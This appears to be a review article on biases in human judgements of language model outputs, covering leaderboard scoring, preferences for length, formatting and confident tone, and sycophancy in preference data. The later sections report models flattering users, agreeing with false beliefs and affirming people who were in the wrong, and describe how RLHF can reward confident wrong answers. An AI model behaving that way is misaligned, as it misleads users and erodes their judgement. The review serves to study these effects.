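# Bias in Human Judgements of Language Model Outputs: Persuasion, Framing, Location and Time

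## How people's judgements of model outputs are collected and scored

In human evaluation of language models, one or more people rate a model's answer to a prompt or choose between it and another answer, and a statistical procedure combines many such judgements into a score. Developers depend on human evaluation because much of what people want from a language model, such as advice, an essay or a clear explanation, has no answer key that a computer could check against. Public leaderboards use the judgements to rank models, and developers use them to train later models.

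An annotator is anyone, paid or unpaid, who judges a model's output. Annotators respond to the quality of an answer, but also to its length, how confident it sounds, whether it flatters them and what they have been told about its source. A bias is an influence other than quality that pushes many judgements in the same direction, so it does not average out. The size of its effect depends on how the judgements are collected and scored.

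### Ratings and comparisons

Annotators usually do one of two tasks. In a rating task, the annotator scores one output on a scale, often from 1 to 5, for overall quality or for a single property such as accuracy. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie.

In principle, ratings give more information than comparisons. If one answer gets a 2 and another a 1, both are poor, which a comparison between them would not reveal. But the scale has no fixed meaning. One person's 3 is another's 4, and the same person may rate the same output differently at different times. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Jasberg and Sizov in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when they rated it again after a short interval. Extreme ratings tend to be more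 stable than those in the middle of the scale, so the problem is worst for outputs that are neither very good nor very bad. Some studies have found two-way choices more consistent than ratings, but an annotator with no strong opinion can still choose "A is marginally better" one day and the reverse the next.

Comparisons also have a practical advantage when the crowd is large and anonymous. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose them for their public leaderboard because they thought they were unlikely to get many different people to apply one grading rubric.

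Neither task measures how useful an output is in practice. Elangovan and colleagues cite an old experiment on computer menus in which participants preferred a two-level menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Similarly, a person who reads two draft emails and picks one may not pick the one that would work better in use.

### Who the annotators are

For many years, researchers usually recruited annotators through online crowd-work marketplaces, where strangers complete small tasks for small payments. Amazon Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 and supplied this labour to research and AI projects for 21 years, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Amazon's notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* confirms that the service has closed permanently, but much of the older evidence on how people judge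 text comes from its workers. Prolific, a marketplace that mainly serves academic studies, remains a common alternative.

AI companies also use contracted raters. The company or a staffing firm hires them for longer periods, trains them on written guidelines and often selects them for a skill such as programming. These raters work more carefully but are a narrower group of people. Any kind of paid annotation can come from surprisingly few people. For Anthropic's HH data set, an early collection of human preferences for training assistants, Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations from only 143 people. That is an average of nearly 2,400 conversations each, so any habit those people shared would affect the whole data set.

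Volunteers also judge model outputs, most famously on Arena, a public website that researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later took the name LMArena and became a company. Anyone may vote, as often as they like. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. Hiding the names prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

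By January 2024, Arena had collected about 243,000 conversations from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text ranking, based on 9,241,799 votes. The voters are volunteers rather than a sample from a defined population, and they judge responses to prompts they chose themselves.

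Arena's fourth button, which marks both answers as bad, adds an absolute judgement to the comparison. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has a threshold r, the lowest quality that would satisfy them. The voter marks both as bad when the better answer falls below this threshold, that is, when max(q_a, q_b) < r. Choosing between the answers requires only q_a and q_b, so a voter whose threshold rises will reject more pairs without necessarily changing their mind about which model is better.

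### From votes to a score

A pile of votes between pairs is not yet a ranking. Most leaderboards produce one with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength score. If model i has strength b_i and model j has strength b_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. Only the difference in strengths matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that i wins (the log-odds). A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version in which a tie counts as half a win for each side, votes that marked both answers as bad are dropped, and a weighting stops frequently matched pairs from dominating.

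The formula can rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the log-odds add up, so the formula predicts that A will beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. The prediction relies on the strong assumption that one number per model is enough and that everyone judges outputs on the same scale from worse to better.

Before adopting Bradley-Terry, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two competitors' ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games. This suits players who improve or decline, but only adds instability when rating models that stay the same. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, reported in the blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that Bradley-Terry gave much steadier ratings.

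Arena kept the chess scale after the change. On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so one unit of log-odds equals 400 / 2.303, or roughly 174 points, and 0.1 units equals about 17 points. Arena also adds 1,000 to every score so that they resemble chess ratings, and calls the whole conversion "purely cosmetic".

| Gap in points | Odds for the stronger model | Expected win rate |
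|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51.0% |
| 17 | 1.10 to 1 | 52.4% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

These conversions matter because the leading models' scores are close. In Arena's November ranking the first five models had 1,527, 1,520, 1,512, 1,512 and 1,507 points. An influence that added 0.1 to a model's log-odds of winning would turn an even contest into one of about 52.5 to 47.5, and would lift the fifth model to second place. Moondra and colleagues observed in May 2026 that only 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth. They give the first model's win probability against the fiftieth as 0.53, but on their own scale it should be 0.57. With either figure, a voter who compared the two would choose the lower-ranked model more than four times in ten.

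Arena publishes each score with a confidence interval, a range meant to account for chance in which votes it received. It uses these intervals to calculate a "rank spread" for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Two models with overlapping spreads count as tied. The intervals and spreads account only for chance, so a preference for long answers shared by most voters would shift the intervals without making them wider.

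### How judgements pass into a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same judgements to train language models. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts it until the Bradley-Terry formula, with those scores in place of b_i and b_j, assigns a high probability to the answers that annotators picked. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scores well. No person reads most of these answers. If annotators choose the more confident of two equally accurate answers 57% of the time, a reward model that predicts their choices well will score the more confident answer about 0.28 higher in log-odds. Training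 will then push the language model to sound confident on every prompt, including those where it is wrong.

Arena's *How It Works* states that the company passes some of its visitors' feedback to model developers, so a leaderboard vote may influence future models as well as rank current ones.

### Random error, bias and disagreement

Two annotators may judge the same pair of answers differently because one was tired, misread a line or had no real preference and guessed. This random error favours neither answer, so it averages out as votes accumulate. The standard error of a win rate measures how far the rate typically differs from its true value by chance. For n independent votes and a true rate of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For evenly matched models, it is 5 percentage points at 100 votes, 0.5 at 10,000 and 0.05 at a million.

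That formula does not account for bias. Suppose two models are equally good, but one has a writing style that raises its expected win rate from 50% to 57%. Collecting more votes does not correct this. With 100 votes, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which still includes the correct value of 50%. With 10,000 votes, it runs from 56% to 58%, and a reader who trusts it would wrongly conclude that one model is better. If the model had the same advantage against every equally good opponent, it would gain 49 points on the leaderboard scale. In Arena's November ranking, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth.

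In practice the standard error is too small. One person's votes are not independent of each other, so 10,000 votes from 143 people provide less information than one vote each from 10,000 people.

Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 points a month because voters' standards changed. Chance alone would move a percentage based on that many votes by only about 0.03 points. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This share held steady because voters were comparing the two answers with each other, not because the sample was large.

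People can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. One reader wants a short answer and another wants the reasoning, and each votes accordingly. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and object to treating all such differences as noise. They cite work by Patton and colleagues on Twitter posts from vulnerable populations in Chicago. Community members marked more of the posts as aggressive than student annotators did, so an average of the two groups would not represent either group's judgement. The review attributes the difference to the community members' wish to protect their own neighbourhoods.

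Bradley-Terry scores do not distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of all voters always prefer model A and the other half always prefer model B, the two models receive equal scores, just as they would if every voter chose at random. Moondra and colleagues argue that something like this happens on Arena. In a set of about 89,000 comparisons, they found that most decisive votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. The paper gives the share as nearly two-thirds in one place and 72% in another. This proves little by itself, since votes on two evenly matched models would cancel whatever the reason. Their better evidence is that the models' scores spread much further apart when the models are ranked separately within each language, while groups of votes drawn at random show no comparable spread.

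A model could win 57% of comparisons because it is slightly better, because it is equally good but has a more appealing style, or because most of the annotators share a taste that favours it. Vote totals cannot distinguish these explanations without further information from repeated judgements by the same person, experiments that change only one feature of an answer, or records of who the annotators are. Statistical corrections also need such information, whether they remove the estimated effect of length and formatting (style control) or reweight groups of annotators to match a target population (post-stratification).

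### What agreement between annotators measures

Researchers who give the same items to several annotators usually report how far they agreed. The raw percentage misleads, because people who always give the most common answer will agree often without looking. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed among the annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all their labels were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance. For unordered categories, any two different labels count as one disagreement, while for numerical ratings a 1 against a 5 counts more than a 3 against a 4.

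Suppose two annotators each label 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and agree on 90. If the 200 labels divide evenly between the two categories, the annotators would disagree by chance on about 50% of answers, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80. If they still agree on 90 answers but 190 of the 200 labels are "acceptable", they would disagree by chance on only 9.5%, and alpha drops to about −0.05.

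A low alpha is often a useful sign that the instructions are unclear. Elangovan and colleagues recommend having experts label a few items independently and revising the instructions if they disagree, since even a question like "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves open whether a toy dog counts. But a low alpha may also come from real differences of view, such as those between the students and the community members in Chicago, in which case new instructions would hide the difference without resolving it.

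A high alpha is easier to misread. Alpha measures whether annotators would give the same labels again, and a shared bias makes that more likely. If two annotators always choose the longer of two answers, they will agree on every pair. Over 100 pairs where the longer answer is better half the time and on the left half the time, they will reach an alpha of 1 but be wrong about 50 pairs. Payment can also increase agreement. Munir and colleagues report that crowd workers learn to avoid unusual judgements because a requester may refuse to pay for answers that depart from the instructions. Some of the agreement in paid data sets will therefore reflect guesses about what the requester wanted.

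Agreement between voters can rarely be measured on Arena, because each voter writes their own prompt and usually nobody else judges the same two answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore asked expert raters to judge a sample of the conversations, and found that the experts agreed well with the crowd. This suggests that visitors don't vote carelessly, but it doesn't rule out a preference for long, polished or confident answers that experts and voters share.

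## Length, formatting and a confident tone

Surface features are properties of an answer's form, such as its length, formatting or tone, that can vary while the content stays the same. Annotators who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer's content often judge it by its surface features. Experts and ordinary voters can both prefer long, polished and confident answers because they notice those qualities immediately, while checking whether an answer is correct takes work.

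### Why form stands in for content

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much different kinds of error lower an annotator's overall rating. They recruited crowd workers on Prolific to judge 900 outputs, most of them from four language models. One group rated each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a second group marked which of ten kinds of error each output contained. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less.

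Annotators agreed more about refusals, which are easy to spot, than about factual errors, which may require a search. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar in purpose to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. The instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but annotators received £0.60 for each pair of outputs and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading two outputs and checking both for every kind of error.

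People's general impression of an answer can also affect how they judge a specific property of it, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. An irrelevant answer can still be factually correct, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, but annotators still marked more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that a low opinion of the answer led people to find more wrong with it. If so, people would also find fewer errors in an answer that makes a good first impression.

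*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) followed three evaluators through three rounds of judging chatbot answers. In the first two rounds they scored answers on separate criteria, but they confused correctness with depth and relevance with consistency, and their scores mostly tracked their overall impression of the answer. Length, formality and the number of citations improved that impression, sometimes even when the cited sources were poor or the links did not work. In the third round, Gemini correctly stated that a UNESCO charter named in the question did not exist, then listed the changes the question had asked about anyway. None of the evaluators objected. All three belonged to the research team, and the study did not experimentally vary the form of the answers, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure its size.

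### Length

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether length could outweigh accuracy. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each kind in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers then edited by hand any answer that lacked the intended errors. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

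On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers made 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo scores on the same scale as Arena's.

| Kind of answer | Words | Score from crowd workers | Score from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1,029 |
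| Several major factual errors | 100 | 1,025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors | 50 | 937 | 832 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar | 100 | 1,015 | 1,108 |

The crowd workers put the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. The experts put the short correct answers 137 points higher. Among correct answers, both groups preferred the long version to the short one, the experts by 133 points and the crowd by 121. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, against 880 for the crowd, so the experts' scores are rough. They suggest that the experts noticed more errors but liked length about as much as the crowd did.

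Wu and Aji reran the comparisons with separate votes on accuracy, helpfulness and language to test whether the crowd workers had noticed the errors but cared more about detail. On accuracy, the crowd gave short correct answers a score of 963 and short answers with several major errors a score of 955. Workers who had noticed the errors would have given the second group a clearly lower score, so most of them had probably not checked.

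In the experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

People don't reward every kind of length. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to hold the content constant. They told GPT-4o to lengthen an answer and then to shorten the result, changing nothing else each time. They compared these two rewrites with each other so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, plus or minus about 10 points. Four reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time on average.

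The contrast with Wu and Aji's crowd probably has two causes. A 100-word answer to a general question has room for more advice than a 50-word one, while much of the added text in the later experiment was padding. The later annotators also had reason to take more care, as they had passed an assessment for AI tasks, judged no more than three pairs in each study and had to justify every choice in writing. Even so, they often disagreed about length. Where there was a majority, all three agreed on only about one pair in six.

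### Formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a writer can turn a sentence into a list without adding anything. One example from Bharadwaj and colleagues gives three benefits of exercise, once in a sentence and once as a numbered list. Reward models chose the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. This is the largest effect of form on people in any of the experiments here. The paper's appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery at the step that should remove structure, so it is unclear which instruction was used.

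The preference is weaker in ordinary data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer contained a list, annotators chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. Answers in such data differ in many other ways, and those differences often determine which one annotators choose.

A layout that people like can still be worse for checking an answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but simpler step-by-step traces helped them verify the reasoning better. With the formats they preferred, participants more often marked correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check.

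### Jargon and complex language

Hosking and colleagues suspected that technical language makes a writer seem knowledgeable, and so makes the content seem true. In a second experiment they gave models hidden instructions to write in simple or complex language, or in a cautious or assertive tone, and collected judgements of 1,500 outputs. The three authors checked 300 of the outputs themselves, because the instructions might also change how many mistakes a model makes.

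Complex answers tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.53 between perceived complexity and overall quality. But the crowd workers marked factual errors at similar rates in both groups, in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones. The authors found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones. So the crowd workers missed most errors in both groups, and because the complex answers had fewer errors, a reader who trusted them slightly more might have been right.

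When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to existing answers, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. In the training data, however, annotators chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the comparisons where only one answer had it. The likely reason is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with expert content or respond to a technical question, whereas the experiment added them to answers to everyday questions. A reward model trained on the ordinary data can learn to reward the jargon instead of the qualities that led people to choose those answers.

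### A confident tone

Tone had a much larger effect on error detection. This table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which crowd workers and the authors marked a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd marked errors in cautious answers at more than half the authors' rate, but in assertive answers at only about one eleventh of it. They also marked the most errors in the group where the authors found the fewest. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers were often shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

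The figures come from about 60 answers for each instruction, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly due to chance. The authors also concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. But neither problem easily explains the 22-point gap between the crowd and the authors on assertive answers. More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68), although people may simply see good answers as more assertive.

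*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports a similar effect of wording. People were least confident in answers whose explanations included "I am not sure", more confident when the wording was "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it expressed high confidence. Trusting a hedged answer less is sensible if the hedge reflects real doubt, but a mistake if the tone comes from something else, such as the hidden instructions in the earlier experiment.

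### When a longer answer really is better

Some of these preferences may be good judgement. A longer answer may cover something that a shorter one leaves out, and a recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps than in a paragraph. On this view, style is part of quality, and removing its influence would make the judgements worse. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares scientific texts with paraphrases by a language model. Readers favoured the paraphrases, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. Clarity is a merit in a scientific text, so it would be odd to call a preference for clearer writing a bias.

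The objection is strongest against studies that only observe what people choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public data set from late 2023 in which 1,396 people from many countries rated 29,347 responses by 21 models. Participants first scored the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factual, informative content averaged 88.7. The survey did not ask about length. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer than average received 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.93 more points. These estimates adjust for differences between models and for a response's position on the screen.

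Chen and colleagues also computed a text measure for each of seven surveyed qualities. For factual content, they used the density of numbers and capitalised words. People who said a quality mattered more to them gave its text measure almost no extra weight, with an average difference of 0.09 points (standard error 0.08).

Higher ratings for longer responses do not necessarily mean that people care less about facts than they say. The median response had only 57 words, so a longer one will often have more to offer. The text measures were also crude. When Chen and colleagues instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model, stated priorities did predict ratings, with an average effect of 0.85 points. People who said they cared about factual content gave higher ratings to models that others found factual.

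Length could still have an indirect effect through that perception, because participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Nobody checked the facts, so the data don't show whether participants were right. In later turns of the conversations, where participants compared two responses from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.84 points. This suggests that other differences between the models' responses account for part of the original figure.

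Participants had some insight into their own taste for length. Those who had written comments asking for shorter answers later gave length less weight in their ratings. So asking people directly about length would reveal more about how they rate answers than asking how much they value facts.

To separate form from content, a researcher has to write two versions of the same answer that differ in one surface feature and show both to annotators in random order. If the facts, reasoning and omissions are the same, a consistent preference must come from the form. Of the studies here that compare people's preferences, the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues comes closest to this design, but they could not hold content entirely fixed. In their example about exercise, the longer answer specifies 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, while the short one does neither.

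Wu and Aji varied length and errors independently, so the effects of the two can be compared, but their long and short answers did not have the same content. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone through instructions that may also have changed the error rate, so they had to count the errors themselves. Chen and colleagues had only existing ratings, and style control has a similar limitation because it adjusts votes on answers that differ in content as well as form.

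*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate length from quality, even with expert judges. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to different standards of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. For a follow-up, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the best one. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the best document 43.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% on the original pairs.

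Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model. Let Q be the part of the preference unrelated to length and L the part that goes with length, both in percentage points. Length helped the best document at first and hurt it after the change, so

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage was therefore associated with length. The 95% intervals are wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q.

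The researchers warn that L is not a pure measure of bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. Another result suggests that length itself had some effect.

In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the two were closest in length and 65.7% when they differed most in length. If the lawyers had been weighing the extra analysis, a larger difference in length should have mattered more, so they may have responded mainly to which document was longer.

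Even when two answers differ only in form, preferring one can be sensible if its form helps the reader. Testing this requires measuring what readers can do with each version, such as find an error or follow an instruction. The experiments on explanation length included such a measure, and the extra words raised confidence without improving judgement. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test whether people used the structured answers any better, so the strong preference for them could be a bias or a reasonable choice.

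## Flattery and agreement with the annotator

An answer can also win annotators' approval by agreeing with their beliefs, praising their work or assuring them that they behaved well. Researchers call this sycophancy when the facts or the person's interests do not warrant it.

A model that contradicts a user who is right has made a mistake, so agreement is not in itself a fault. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes deference to the user as one case of how models constantly revise their answers in response to new information. On this view, a model is sycophantic when it gives a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it warrants. So if annotators prefer agreement, researchers must check whether the users were right before calling the preference a bias.

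### Why affirmation earns approval

People enjoy approval, even from machines. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the brain responds to social rewards, such as being liked or understood, much as it does to material ones. It also cites Nass and colleagues (1996), who found that users preferred computers that flattered them.

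But annotators can favour agreement without enjoying it. Suppose an annotator believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help planning a visit to the national parliament there. One answer suggests hotels in Sydney, while the other explains that the parliament is in Canberra. If the annotator feels sure and does not look it up, they will mistake the correction for an error and mark it down. Instructions to reward accuracy would not help, because the annotator believes they are already doing so.

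Both effects should be strongest when the annotator also wrote the prompt. Someone judging answers to a stranger's prompt isn't flattered by praise of the stranger, and may not share the stranger's mistake. People who write their own prompts often reveal what they think, so a model can repeat it back to them. Every voter on Arena judges answers to their own prompts. Having someone else judge the answers would reduce both effects, but that person would know less about what the user needed.

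Annotators may also fail to notice that an answer is flattering them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Beliefs, work and conduct

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several sycophantic behaviours, including unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise and unwarranted moral validation. These behaviours differ in how easy they are to detect.

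Agreement with a false belief is the easiest kind of sycophancy to detect, because a researcher can check the belief against the facts. A short remark is often enough to produce it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a study of seven model families in which remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

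No correct answer exists against which to check praise for a user's work, but researchers can test for flattery by keeping the work the same and changing what the user says about it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants of the time to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. The comments were more positive when users said they had written the text or liked it, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

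Validation of a user's conduct is harder to identify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that a model can validate a user's conduct by disagreeing with them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply both contradicts and flatters the user.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tests for this without deciding whose moral standards are correct. It describes each of 1,591 personal conflicts from both sides. A model that applied one standard throughout would clear one side and blame the other. On average, the 11 tested models told both sides they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. An annotator normally sees only the reply to their own side, so they can't make this comparison.

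### An early analysis of preference data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a taste for agreement in the data that developers used to train assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH data set, also known as HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a regression to the annotators' choices:

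P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

Here φᵢ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they do not differ. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a sum of weighted features in place of the difference in strength.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also increased a response's probability of being chosen. Any one feature changed that probability by at most about 6 percentage points.

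That is a modest effect, and it covers users who were right as well as users who were wrong.

A further experiment in the same paper used prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. A model produced 4,096 responses that agreed with the user, and a reward model picked the best of them. Five crowd workers compared this sycophantic response with a truthful one that explained the mistake. They mostly preferred the truthful response, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognise as false. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

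These crowd workers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. Flattery aimed at an imaginary user was unlikely to sway them, so the experiment mostly measured whether they could tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. Sharma and colleagues expected annotators who held the misconception themselves to give less reliable feedback than outsiders like these.

### Advice about personal conflicts

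Cheng and colleagues had people judge replies that were about them, or that they imagined were about them. They first measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama that newer ones have since replaced. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had ruled that the poster was in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts.

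The researchers report that, across all their data, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, since it is the average of the figures for the three data sets (48, 51 and 47).

Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict adapted from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either affirmed this person's actions or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

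The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming reply, in points on seven-point scales.

| Participant's judgement | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
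| I trust the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| I trust the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants' letters to the other person in the conflict showed the same pattern. Of those who had received the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the affirming one. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

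These results depended on whether the reply took the participant's side, and a friendly tone does not explain them. One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings or to participants' view of their own conduct.

No participant compared two replies, so the experiments do not directly show how often an affirming reply would win a vote, but the ratings allow a rough estimate. The published confidence interval for the real conflicts implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, then about 59% of the time a participant who had talked to the sycophantic model would give a higher rating than one who had talked to the other model.

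Some of that advantage may come from a dislike of criticism. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took these as approval, so participants received either approval or disapproval.

The experiments also do not show how much the annotator's personal stake matters. The effect on quality ratings was smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, the opposite of what one would expect if a personal stake were decisive. But outsiders agreed who was at fault in the imagined conflicts, and nobody had established that for the real ones. A cleaner test would have the person concerned and a stranger judge the same reply.

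### How far ordinary votes favour agreement

If people like affirmation this much, the preference should be visible in large data sets of everyday comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked three of them: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a set of judgements by annotators in five countries designed to study diverse values. Unlike the earlier regression, it separated cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where it was not.

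The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each data set and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and scored each response from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). The margin in the table below is the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was.

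| Data set | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

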